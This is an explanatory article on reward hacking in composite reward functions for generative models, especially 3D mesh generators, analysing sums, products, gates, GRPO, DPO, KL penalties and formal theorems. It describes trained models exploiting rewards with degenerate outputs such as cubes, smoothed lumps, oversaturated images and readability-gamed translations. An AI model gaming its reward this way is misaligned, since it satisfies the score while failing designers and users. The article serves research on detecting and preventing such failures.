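# Reward hacking in hand-designed composite reward functions for generative models

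## Generative models, rewards and meshes

Reward hacking means gaining reward without improving what the reward's designer wanted, or while making it worse. Generative models learn from many examples to produce images, 3D shapes, drawings or designs. Reward hacking matters for these models because developers increasingly add a second round of training, in which a scoring rule grades the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs with higher scores. People often write the scoring rule by hand. They choose several properties that a computer can measure and combine the measurements into a single number, called a composite reward. Each measured property is a term of the reward. Many rewards also include a gate, a pass-or-fail check that removes the reward or disqualifies the output on failure.

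A developer training a model to generate 3D chairs might use a reward with three terms: similarity to a reference chair, regularity of the faces and absence of holes. Suppose the model produces a recognisable chair with a small hole and some ragged faces, and also produces a plain cube. The cube is a poor chair, but its faces are regular and its surface is closed, so it gets the maximum score on two of the three terms. With some weights the cube outscores the chair, and training then makes cubes more likely. The cube is a degenerate output, meaning a trivial or broken one that still satisfies some or all of the terms. Once the model gains reward by producing cubes, the cube is also an exploit, meaning a specific kind of output that scores highly without being good.

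### Why generators get a second round of training

During pre-training, the first round of training, a model learns to imitate its examples by lowering a number called the loss. The loss usually measures how probable the model makes the examples or how well it reconstructs them. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe such losses as stand-ins that often fit poorly with human perception, meaning or physical plausibility.

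Meshes are the surfaces of flat faces that 3D artists work with, and the losses used to pre-train mesh generators do not directly measure the quality of the finished surface. The generator MeshFlow compresses an artist's mesh into numerical codes, one for each corner point. Pre-training adds noise to the codes and teaches a network to predict the difference between the noise and the clean codes. A separate decoder later turns codes into a surface. *PostMesh* (Kwon, 2026) points out that the long thin triangles and loose fragments in MeshFlow's output exist only in the decoded mesh, while the loss depends only on the codes. Other generators write a mesh as a sequence of tokens, as a language model writes text. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) describes one that uses nine tokens for each triangle, three coordinates for each of three corners, and trains on fixed-length segments of the sequence. Its loss does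 not directly measure whether the finished surface closes. Programs for computer-aided design (CAD) and vector drawings have the same problem, since their pre-training compares text with text while the user cares about the executed program or the rendered picture.

Ordinary training cannot simply add the missing measurements to the loss, because it has to calculate how a tiny change in the network would change the loss, and a count of holes changes only in whole steps. Kwon's decoder also prevents that calculation. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished output.

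People could supply the scores. DeepMesh, an earlier mesh generator, learned from pairs of meshes that human annotators had compared. *Mesh-RFT* criticises this approach as slow, expensive and subjective, and notes that it limited the training data to 5,000 samples. Its own scoring formulas could grade eight variants for each of 10,000 meshes without an annotator. Formulas also suit properties that have a definite answer. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to count with the reward $1-|N_{gen}-N_{ref}|/N_{ref}$, where $N_{gen}$ is the number of objects in the picture and $N_{ref}$ is the number requested. A picture with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75, however realistic the giraffes look. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) centre their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, on this loss of information. They argue that a reward compresses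 a rich human goal into a simple score, so very different outputs can receive the same one.

### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Training uses scores to adjust those probabilities, and two methods for doing this are common in this field.

Group-relative training, usually with the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares outputs for the same input. The model produces a group of them and the reward function scores each one. Training then computes an advantage for each output by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

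$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on the size of each update. For example, four chairs with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other algorithms because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for the same prompt.

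Because advantages depend on the group rather than an absolute standard, a cube among badly broken chairs can be the best of its group, and training will reinforce it. The calculation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 produce the same advantages as the four chairs above, though the gap between best and worst is twenty times smaller and may reflect nothing an artist would notice. Wang and colleagues list this magnification among the causes of reward hacking in visual generators.

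The other method uses preference pairs, a better and a worse output for the same input. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the standard version, DPO, for language models. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{ref}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{ref}(l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a stronger effect when the model currently orders the two wrongly. Either human judges or a formula can pick the winner. *Mesh-RFT* forms all 28 pairs from eight candidate meshes and keeps a pair only if one mesh beats the other on all three of its measures. The loss depends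 on the gap between winner and loser, and Kwon notes that the model can reduce the loss while getting worse at producing both, provided it gets worse at the loser faster.

Both methods can include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model as it was before reward training. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. They also restate the exact solution,

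$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and show that DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

Suppose the original model produces one cube for every 1,000 chairs, and a cube scores 0.2 higher than a chair. According to the formula, with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of a cube rise by a factor of $e^2$, to about seven cubes per 1,000 chairs. With the same flawed reward but $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^{10}$, and the ideal solution has about 22 cubes for every chair.

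Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps in practice. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it, though the run with the penalty took longer. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) likewise reports that a moderate penalty reduced early hacking when training used several rewards, without lowering the final scores. However, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. Runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards.

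The exact solution suggests how both could be right. Among outputs with equal reward, the penalty favours those the original model produced often. It therefore steers training towards good pictures if they can earn the full reward, but if only bad pictures reach the top scores, it can merely limit how far the model moves towards them.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is used in training. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

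In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

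Safe omissions of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy can rank single outputs correctly and still be hackable. For example, if the true values of a cube, a rough chair and a fine chair are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.3 and 1, the proxy ranks them correctly. But a model that always makes rough chairs has a proxy score of 0.3 and a true value of 0.8, while one that makes fine chairs half the time and cubes the other half averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

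The same authors prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects its conditions. The theorem is of limited use here because a generator's probabilities vary continuously.

The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach the policy that would exploit it. A weakness inferred from a published formula is therefore weaker evidence than an exploit observed in a training run. A guard, a rule added to a reward to close one known exploit, shows that the designer took the failure seriously, but not necessarily that anyone had observed it.

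Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the original model's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the original model did. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the extra training made the model worse.

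Reward hacking requires an error that consistently favours the same kind of output. Random errors, such as score changes caused by a random camera angle, slow learning but largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on an imperfect reward created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place, contrary to the common expectation that such a reward is harmless at worst. In a chart question-answering task, a reward for correct formatting alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

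Not every bad output is a hack. MeshFlow produced thin triangles before any reward was used. A model with too little training produces poor chairs that also score poorly, and more training should improve both. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which the reward keeps rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated.

Trade-offs are harder to separate from hacking. Kwon's model averages 728 faces per mesh and reproduces sharp creases less well than a rival with 2,344. Kwon thinks this is probably because extra faces make creases easier to keep. Someone who wants a light, editable mesh may accept that. Wang and colleagues do count some trade-offs as hacking, such as gigantic lettering that satisfies a reward for legible text but ruins the picture. A sensible test is whether the designer would still accept the trade-off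 after seeing the outputs, though this leaves some cases in doubt. When Liu and colleagues trained on a learned score of human preference without a KL penalty, the images kept their quality, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. They call this reward hacking, but a user who needs one good poster might not mind. On the GenEval task, the damage showed up in held-out quality measures, which were not part of the reward.

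For visual generators in general, the survey by Wang and colleagues describes visible damage such as artificial textures and duplicated objects, collapse onto a few outputs such as blank images or motionless video clips, and the loss of other abilities. Its remedies include rule-based environments such as CAD compilers, which check outputs exactly. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, however, found that hacking was typically more severe with checkable rewards than with learned human-preference rewards. An exact check of one property does not protect the rest of the image, and backgrounds became simpler or vanished.

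### Meshes and how to measure them

A mesh consists of vertices (points in space), edges that join pairs of vertices, and flat faces that the edges enclose. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces.

On a closed, well-formed surface, every edge belongs to exactly two faces. An edge that belongs to only one is a boundary edge, often part of the rim of a hole. *Mesh-RFT* computes the ratio of boundary edges to all edges and treats a value above 0.002 as a likely sign of damage in its data, which are mostly closed meshes. Removing one face of a cube turns 4 of its 12 edges into boundary edges, a ratio of 0.33. An edge that belongs to three or more faces is non-manifold, like the line where an inner wall meets the floors of two rooms. Many 3D tools reject such edges.

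A component is a connected piece of the mesh. Artists often build an object from several components, so four separate legs on a chair are not a defect, but a speck of two triangles floating beside the chair is.

Artists prefer quads, or four-sided faces, because quads line up in strips. A quad strip is a path that enters each quad through one side and leaves through the opposite side into the next quad. It ends at a triangle, a boundary edge or a non-manifold edge, unless it returns to its start, in which case it is a ring. Kwon explains that this regular flow makes it easier to predict how a mesh will behave when an artist selects parts of it, subdivides it, bends it or flattens it for painting. Many generators produce only triangles, so the scoring code first merges neighbouring pairs into quads where they are nearly flat and reasonably square. A cube is ideal by these standards because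 it has three rings of four quads, every quad lies on two of them, and every corner is a right angle.

Structure of this sort doesn't show whether the object is a chair, so designers compare its surface with a reference surface. They usually sample points on both and find, for each point, the nearest point on the other surface. Chamfer distance averages these gaps, and Hausdorff distance takes the largest. Suppose a chair lacks one thin spindle that has 1% of the reference points, and those points are on average 0.2 from the output. The omission adds only 0.002 to the average gap from the reference to the output, but it makes the Hausdorff distance at least 0.2. Both distances ignore how the faces fit together, so a tangle of ragged triangles can score very well on both.

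Intersection over union (IoU) is the area or volume that two shapes share, divided by the area or volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Kwon applies it to silhouettes, where a missing chair leg changes the outline but a sunken seat may not. A crude shape can still get a partial score. If a chair's silhouette fills 40% of the rectangle around it, a solid box of the same height and width has an IoU of 0.4 from that side.

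## How sums, products and gates can reward bad outputs

A solid box is a poor match for a chair, but a reward that sums its terms still adds the box's IoU of 0.4 to its high scores for clean faces and a closed surface. The formula that combines the terms determines how far those high scores can offset the poor shape.

Suppose each output has three scores between 0 and 1: $v$ for validity (a closed surface without faulty edges), $q$ for quad quality and $s$ for shape match. A genuine chair has minor flaws and only moderately regular faces. A cube scores 1 on both $v$ and $q$. A smoothed lump has neat quads and fills roughly the same space as the chair, but has no separate legs or back. The table gives the rewards for these invented outputs under three rules: the sum $0.4v+0.4q+0.2s$, the product $vqs$, and a gated rule that returns $q$ if $v$ is at least 0.8 and $s$ is at least 0.5, and 0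 otherwise.

| Output | $v$ | $q$ | $s$ | Sum | Product | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Cube | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smoothed lump | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 1 |

The product and the gated rule stop the cube, but none of the three rules stops the lump.

Different weights would fix this case. If $v$ and $q$ share the remaining weight equally, the chair scores higher than the lump once the weight on shape passes about 0.43. But above 0.8, the chair scores lower than a tangle of ragged triangles with scores of (0.5, 0.1, 1). A designer has to know about both the lump and the tangle to choose a weight between those limits.

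No formula that uses only $v$, $q$ and $s$ can distinguish between outputs with identical scores. A second chair could also score (0.9, 0.5, 0.9) but have quads that run the wrong way across the joints that an artist needs to bend, and it would receive the same reward as the first. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues calls such a set of outputs an equivalence class. Changing the formula changes which flaws can be exploited, but distinguishing between these two chairs requires another measurement.

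### Five ways to combine terms

A weighted sum has the form

$$R = \sum_k w_k t_k$$

where $t_k$ is a term and $w_k$ its weight. The weights fix an exchange rate between terms. In the example, 0.1 of quad quality makes up for 0.2 of shape match. The cube gives up 0.7 of shape match compared with the chair, which costs it 0.14, and gains enough validity and quad quality to earn 0.24. A sum therefore rewards outputs that excel on the cheap terms and abandon an expensive one.

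Designers often subtract penalties from the sum. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a language model to answer medical questions with

$$R = w_b R_{binary} - w_a P_{answer} - w_s P_{structural}$$

The first term rewards a correct answer in the right format. The penalties target two exploits seen in earlier work, stating the answer without reasoning and putting the reasoning in the wrong place. The structural penalty is a fixed amount that applies only when the text before the reasoning block exceeds a set number of words. The formula implies that an introduction one word below the limit receives no structural penalty.

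In a product, $R=\prod_k t_k$, proportional changes matter, so doubling one term offsets halving another. Moving from the chair to the cube doubles $q$ but divides $s$ by 4.5, so the product falls by about half. Moving from the chair to the lump also doubles $q$ but divides $s$ by only 1.8, so the product rises. A product gives a low reward to an output that fails one term completely, but a high reward to one that is mediocre on a hard term and perfect on the others. It also exaggerates differences near zero, since raising a term from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the reward even if nobody could see the improvement.

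A hard gate pays a term only when another measurement $g$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$R = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } g \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Improving $g$ beyond the threshold adds no reward, so outputs tend to settle just past it whenever improving $g$ lowers another score. Suppose a generator can make any compromise on the straight line between the lump and the chair, where each extra 0.1 of shape match lowers quad quality by about 0.13. The gated rule then gives the highest reward to the lump, which barely passes. With the threshold at 0.7, the highest-scoring compromise has $s=0.7$ and $q$ of about 0.76, which still beats the chair's 0.5. Raising the threshold therefore improves the shape match, but the highest reward still goes to an output that barely passes.

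A clipped term limits a measurement to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Kwon uses one to keep the number of faces $F$ near a target $F_t$:

$$r_{fc} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{|\log_2(F/F_t)|}{2.5},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The score is 1 at the target, 0.6 at half or double the target, and 0 for a mesh with more than about 5.7 times too many or too few faces. Meshes with six times and sixty times the target both score 0, so past that limit extra faces don't lower the score further. The term has a weight of 0.15, so missing the target completely could raise the total reward if it added more than 0.15 through other terms. This weakness is inferred from the formula, and Kwon reports no such exploit.

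Bounded scores also cannot distinguish between outputs that have reached the maximum. *GDRO* (2026), a paper on training image generators to render text, reports a case involving *Flow-GRPO*, the image-training method from the previous section. The compared images all received full marks for their task, but the hacked ones had lost most of their detail. Once the text was legible, the text score did not reflect this loss. Training had also pushed the model towards larger, straighter lettering.

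A designer can also set a gate relative to a group of samples. One of Kwon's gates passes a mesh only if its Chamfer distance $d_i$ to the input shape satisfies

$$d_i \le 1.15 \times \text{median}(d_1,\dots,d_G)$$

where $G$ is the number of samples. This adapts the standard to the difficulty of the input, since a fixed limit might fail every attempt at a bicycle and pass every attempt at a box. But the standard also moves with the model. Four meshes at distances of 0.020, 0.022, 0.024 and 0.040 give a limit of about 0.026, and the last one fails. If all four distances triple, the limit triples too and the same three pass. At least half the group always passes this gate, even if every member is a cube. A relative gate therefore rejects outliers but permits a gradual decline of the whole group. Kwon's reward also contains absolute shape terms, and that training run did not drift in this way: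 the average Chamfer distance on test objects fell slightly.

### Easy terms and simple outputs

When a reward adds an easy term to a hard one, training usually improves the easy one first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this in language models trained on competition mathematics. A solution earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO cut the share of overlong solutions on AIME, a hard contest, from 85.6% to 2.1%. Accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, although it rose slightly on four other benchmarks.

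Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME solutions by less than half a percentage point under GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear change. The researchers then tried a gate that awarded the length point only to correct solutions. AIME accuracy under GRPO rose to 53.3%, and 29.2% of solutions exceeded the limit. The gate therefore changed the balance between accuracy and length, which modest reweighting had not done. On the four other benchmarks, however, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly compared with the plain sum.

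Weights also fail to describe a term's real influence because group-relative training responds to differences within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, for very large groups and uncorrelated terms, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the term, including its weight, and $\sigma$ is that of the total reward. Suppose quad quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 and shape match with 0.05, at equal weights. Quad quality then has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage, and shape match only 0.20. The designer gave the terms equal weight, but the update mostly follows one of them.

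This imbalance also appeared in an experiment on translating English into easily readable Japanese, where the reward's readability term varied more than its accuracy term. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese characters at all. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model not used in training preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Two other base models lost less accuracy under the same method, and the judge preferred their trained versions to the originals, so the imbalance does not always lead to degenerate outputs.

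Many mesh terms are easy to satisfy on simple objects. A cube has few edges that could leave a hole, and no curved parts, such as an armrest, where quads must be bent or split. Gates that require a flawless mesh and terms that count defects also favour meshes with fewer faces. If each face independently has a 1% chance of a defect, a mesh with 6 faces is flawless 94% of the time, while one with 600 faces is flawless about 0.2% of the time. Kwon observed a related exploit in which training reduced the number of faces when the reward lacked the face-count term.

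Once all outputs in a group have full marks on the easy terms, those terms add the same constant to every reward and no longer affect the advantage, so the remaining differences come from the hard term. This could lead a model from cubes to lumps, because both have perfect structural scores and the lump has the better shape. Moving from the lump towards the chair lowers quad quality, and under the example's weighted sum the chair gets a lower reward than the lump. In the mathematics experiment, correctness similarly recovered after the length score reached its maximum, but under GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps.

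### When the group comparison misleads

A gate can remove the learning signal. If every output in a group fails, all rewards equal their mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. If each output passes independently with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. When 1% of meshes pass and each group has 16, about 85% of groups provide no learning signal. Training on preference pairs loses less of this signal because a failed mesh can still be the loser of a pair, as in Kwon's method, if another mesh passes.

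When only one output in a group passes the gate, its advantage does not depend on the size of its reward. Suppose 15 meshes receive 0 and the sixteenth receives $r$. The mean is $r/16$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{15}/16$, so $r$ cancels out and the passing mesh has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. A lump that passes with a reward of 0.01 gets the same reinforcement as a fine chair with a reward of 1. The first outputs to pass a strict gate can thus shape later training, and these may well be simple ones.

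Small differences in score also cause trouble, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an illusory advantage, since a slight bias in the scoring model may account for most of the gap between images that are almost equally good. In their experiments, one scoring model made images unnaturally dark while its scores kept rising, and another encouraged oversaturated colours. They also point out that shrinking the advantages would only slow this drift, since the updates would still push the model in the same direction.

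The obvious response is to discard groups whose rewards vary little. Kwon skips any input whose reward standard deviation is below 0.01. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also recommends filtering out such prompts, and it suggests adjusting the division by the standard deviation. Removing the division entirely can backfire. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this when training a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. On a test, the format was correct 76% of the time with standard GRPO and 0% without the division.

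Their main criticism of GRPO is that summing rewards loses information. With two pass-or-fail terms and a group of two outputs, the six possible pairs of totals produce only two patterns of normalised advantages. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give about −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size), while (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all give zeros. When the other output fails both terms, an output that passes both therefore gets no more credit than one that passes only one.

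A total also conceals which terms an output has passed. A ragged mesh with the right shape and a neat cube can both total 1, although a designer would want to treat them differently. GDPO normalises each term separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

GDPO then normalises across the whole batch to keep the scale stable. Before that step, the totals (0, 1) still give −0.71 and 0.71, while (0, 2) gives −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO outperformed GRPO on average in the tool-calling tests and on most of the mathematics benchmarks. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, uses GDPO when a vision-language model scores several aspects of a picture.

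Normalising each term separately does not always break a tie. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one term and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The advantages for each term are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel when summed.

Normalising each term separately distinguishes the outputs when one term is harder to pass than the other. In a group with one ragged mesh of the right shape, two neat cubes and one complete failure, a plain sum gives the first three outputs the same total. Separate normalisation gives the ragged mesh about 0.63 and each cube about 0.37, because only one output passed the shape term. If the group had two ragged meshes and one cube, the cube would score higher. The method favours whichever success is rarer in the group, which helps only if the designer values that success more.

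### What the theorems imply for a finite training run

The lump scores higher than the chair even though the reward measures shape. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the outcome can be worse when a reward omits a property completely. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a shared constraint forces trade-offs between them. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Optimisation continues until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

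If this process settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its floor, because otherwise the optimiser could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. Under the second theorem, for any chosen level of utility, optimisation eventually leaves the person at or below that level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This result holds exactly when the feasible states above each level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, any sufficiently extreme change must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this condition.

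"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. Maximizing the proxy therefore lowers utility from any starting state where it was higher than that.

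A mesh generator with a limited face count has a similar trade-off. Faces used to make a flat panel more regular cannot be used for a joint that has to bend. If the reward ignores bending, the theorem gives a reason to expect training to take faces from the joints. It does not predict when the damage will appear in a run of a thousand updates, and utility in the recommendation example rises before it falls. Clipped and gated terms also violate one of the theorem's assumptions, because they stop raising the proxy once they are satisfied. A single useless mesh cannot be arbitrarily bad in the way the second theorem describes.

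Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, close enough to the starting state, any improvement in the proxy also improves utility. This holds if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the shared constraint and the optimiser wastes no resources. A short run on well-chosen terms can therefore help even when the reward is incomplete, although the theorem doesn't include a limit on the run's length.

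*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a very small error in a proxy reward can lead an agent away from the real goal. The proxy is correct except that it gives a modest reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards that goal. The agent can then earn the highest average reward by staying in that state forever. Quad strips are likewise a means to an editable mesh. But the proof assumes an agent that moves repeatedly between states and maximises its long-run average reward, so it does not carry over directly to a generator that makes one mesh per request.

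Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a reward that merges some distinctions between policies and reverses none. A gate can do this for single outputs and still reverse the ranking of two policies, so it can be hacked, like the proxy in the previous section. Suppose a cube, a lump and a chair have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a gate scores them 0, 1 and 1. Switching from a model that makes 60% chairs and 40% cubes to one that makes only lumps raises the average gate score from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the average true value from 0.6 to 0.5.

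Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the outputs, so unless the proxy and the true reward favour exactly the same shifts of probability, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The theorem on how rarely a proxy is unhackable applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which every probability can vary slightly in any direction. Considering only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

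A finite training run visits finitely many policies, and useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. But a designer cannot know in advance which policies training will visit or whether the chosen reward is safe for them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers only two policies, the original one and the one that maximises the repaired reward, and proves under its assumptions that no hack exists between them.

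*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent harmful switches when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while the true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model, but no higher true value than that model.

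Suppose the original model produces an output with a mistaken reward of 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts raises the average reward by about 1, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006. With a heavy tail, even more extreme rewards allow the same gain with a smaller divergence. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on how training proceeds.

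A composite whose terms all lie between 0 and 1, with weights that sum to 1, cannot fail in this extreme way. A designer can accidentally remove that protection by including a term such as $1/d$ for shape, where $d$ is the distance to the reference, because it grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. Clipping restores a limit, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce another error when extreme values matter, as they do for a stock-trading agent's profits.

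Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty eventually produces arbitrarily high true value. A bounded mesh reward does not meet these conditions, and independence is doubtful in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of true value but occur only among middling outputs. Selecting for extremely high proxy scores then picks middling outputs whose errors raise their scores, and the true value is no better than average. Lumps could be selected in a similar way if the reward makes its largest mistakes on mediocre shapes.

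The ordinary failure can also occur with a bounded reward. In the weighted sum, the lump scores 0.16 higher than the chair, so under the exact solution given earlier, a penalty strength of $\beta=0.02$ would multiply the odds of a lump relative to a chair by about 3,000.

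## PostMesh: nine reward terms and a set of gates for artist meshes

PostMesh combines most of the devices described so far in one training setup: a weighted sum, a clipped term, gates relative to a group, and preference pairs. Kwon designed it to retrain MeshFlow on its own outputs. MeshFlow takes a dense mesh, a detailed surface with tens of thousands of faces, and should output an artist mesh, a compact version made mostly of quads. The 300 test inputs average about 95,000 faces, and MeshFlow's outputs average 609.

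Many of the defects that the reward targets come from the way MeshFlow builds faces. *MeshFlow* (Li, Toisoul et al., 2026) describes a network that gives each vertex a position, a direction pointing out of the surface, and a list of numbers called an edge embedding. A separate step draws an edge between two vertices if their embeddings are close enough, then fills in a triangle wherever three edges form a loop. If one embedding is slightly wrong, an edge can disappear along with the triangles on both sides of it. The code repairs holes with three or four sides but leaves larger ones open. Li and colleagues warn that Chamfer and Hausdorff distance are poor at detecting holes and flipped faces. Flipping a face turns its outside inwards but leaves its surface in the same place, so neither distance changes.

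### The nine terms

The reward is

$$r = 0.2\,(t_{sil}+t_{depth}) + 0.15\,t_{QS} + 0.1\,t_{TS} + 0.05\,(t_{sliver}+t_{val}) + 0.1\,(t_{tiny}+t_{stray}) + 0.15\,r_{fc}$$

where $t$ marks a measurement rescaled so that higher is better, and $r_{fc}$ is the clipped face-count term from the previous section.

| Term | Weight | What it measures | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.2 | IoU of the two outlines, averaged over eight views | A seat that sinks inside the outline |
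| Depth | 0.2 | Average difference in distance from the camera where the outlines overlap | A missing leg, which lies outside the overlap |
| Quad strips (QS) | 0.15 | Share of quads on a ring or a strip of at least four | The wrong shape |
| Topology score (TS) | 0.1 | Share of quads, right angles, even sides, similar neighbours | Strips that cross a joint the wrong way |
| Slivers | 0.05 | Smallest corner of each triangle | The wrong shape |
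| Valence | 0.05 | Number of edges meeting at each vertex | The wrong shape |
| Tiny pieces | 0.1 | Number of components with at most four faces | A floating piece with five faces |
| Stray pieces | 0.1 | Area of components that each cover under 1% of the surface and are open or have at most four faces | A small, closed floating piece with more faces |
| Face count | 0.15 | Closeness to a target number of faces | Faces in the wrong places |

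Kwon gives the sum of the weights as 1, but the printed values add up to 1.10. Rounding the weights to two decimals could explain at most 0.045 of the difference. The calculations below use the printed values.

The silhouette and depth terms each catch some errors that the other misses, but the depth term is an average, so a recess that covers 5% of the overlap and is a tenth as deep as the object's diagonal changes that average by only 0.005. All eight cameras circle the object from 20 degrees above the horizontal, so none of them shows a flat underside. A crate without a bottom would get full marks from both terms, and no other term counts boundary edges on a large component. This weakness follows from the published camera settings, and Kwon doesn't report any output that exploits it.

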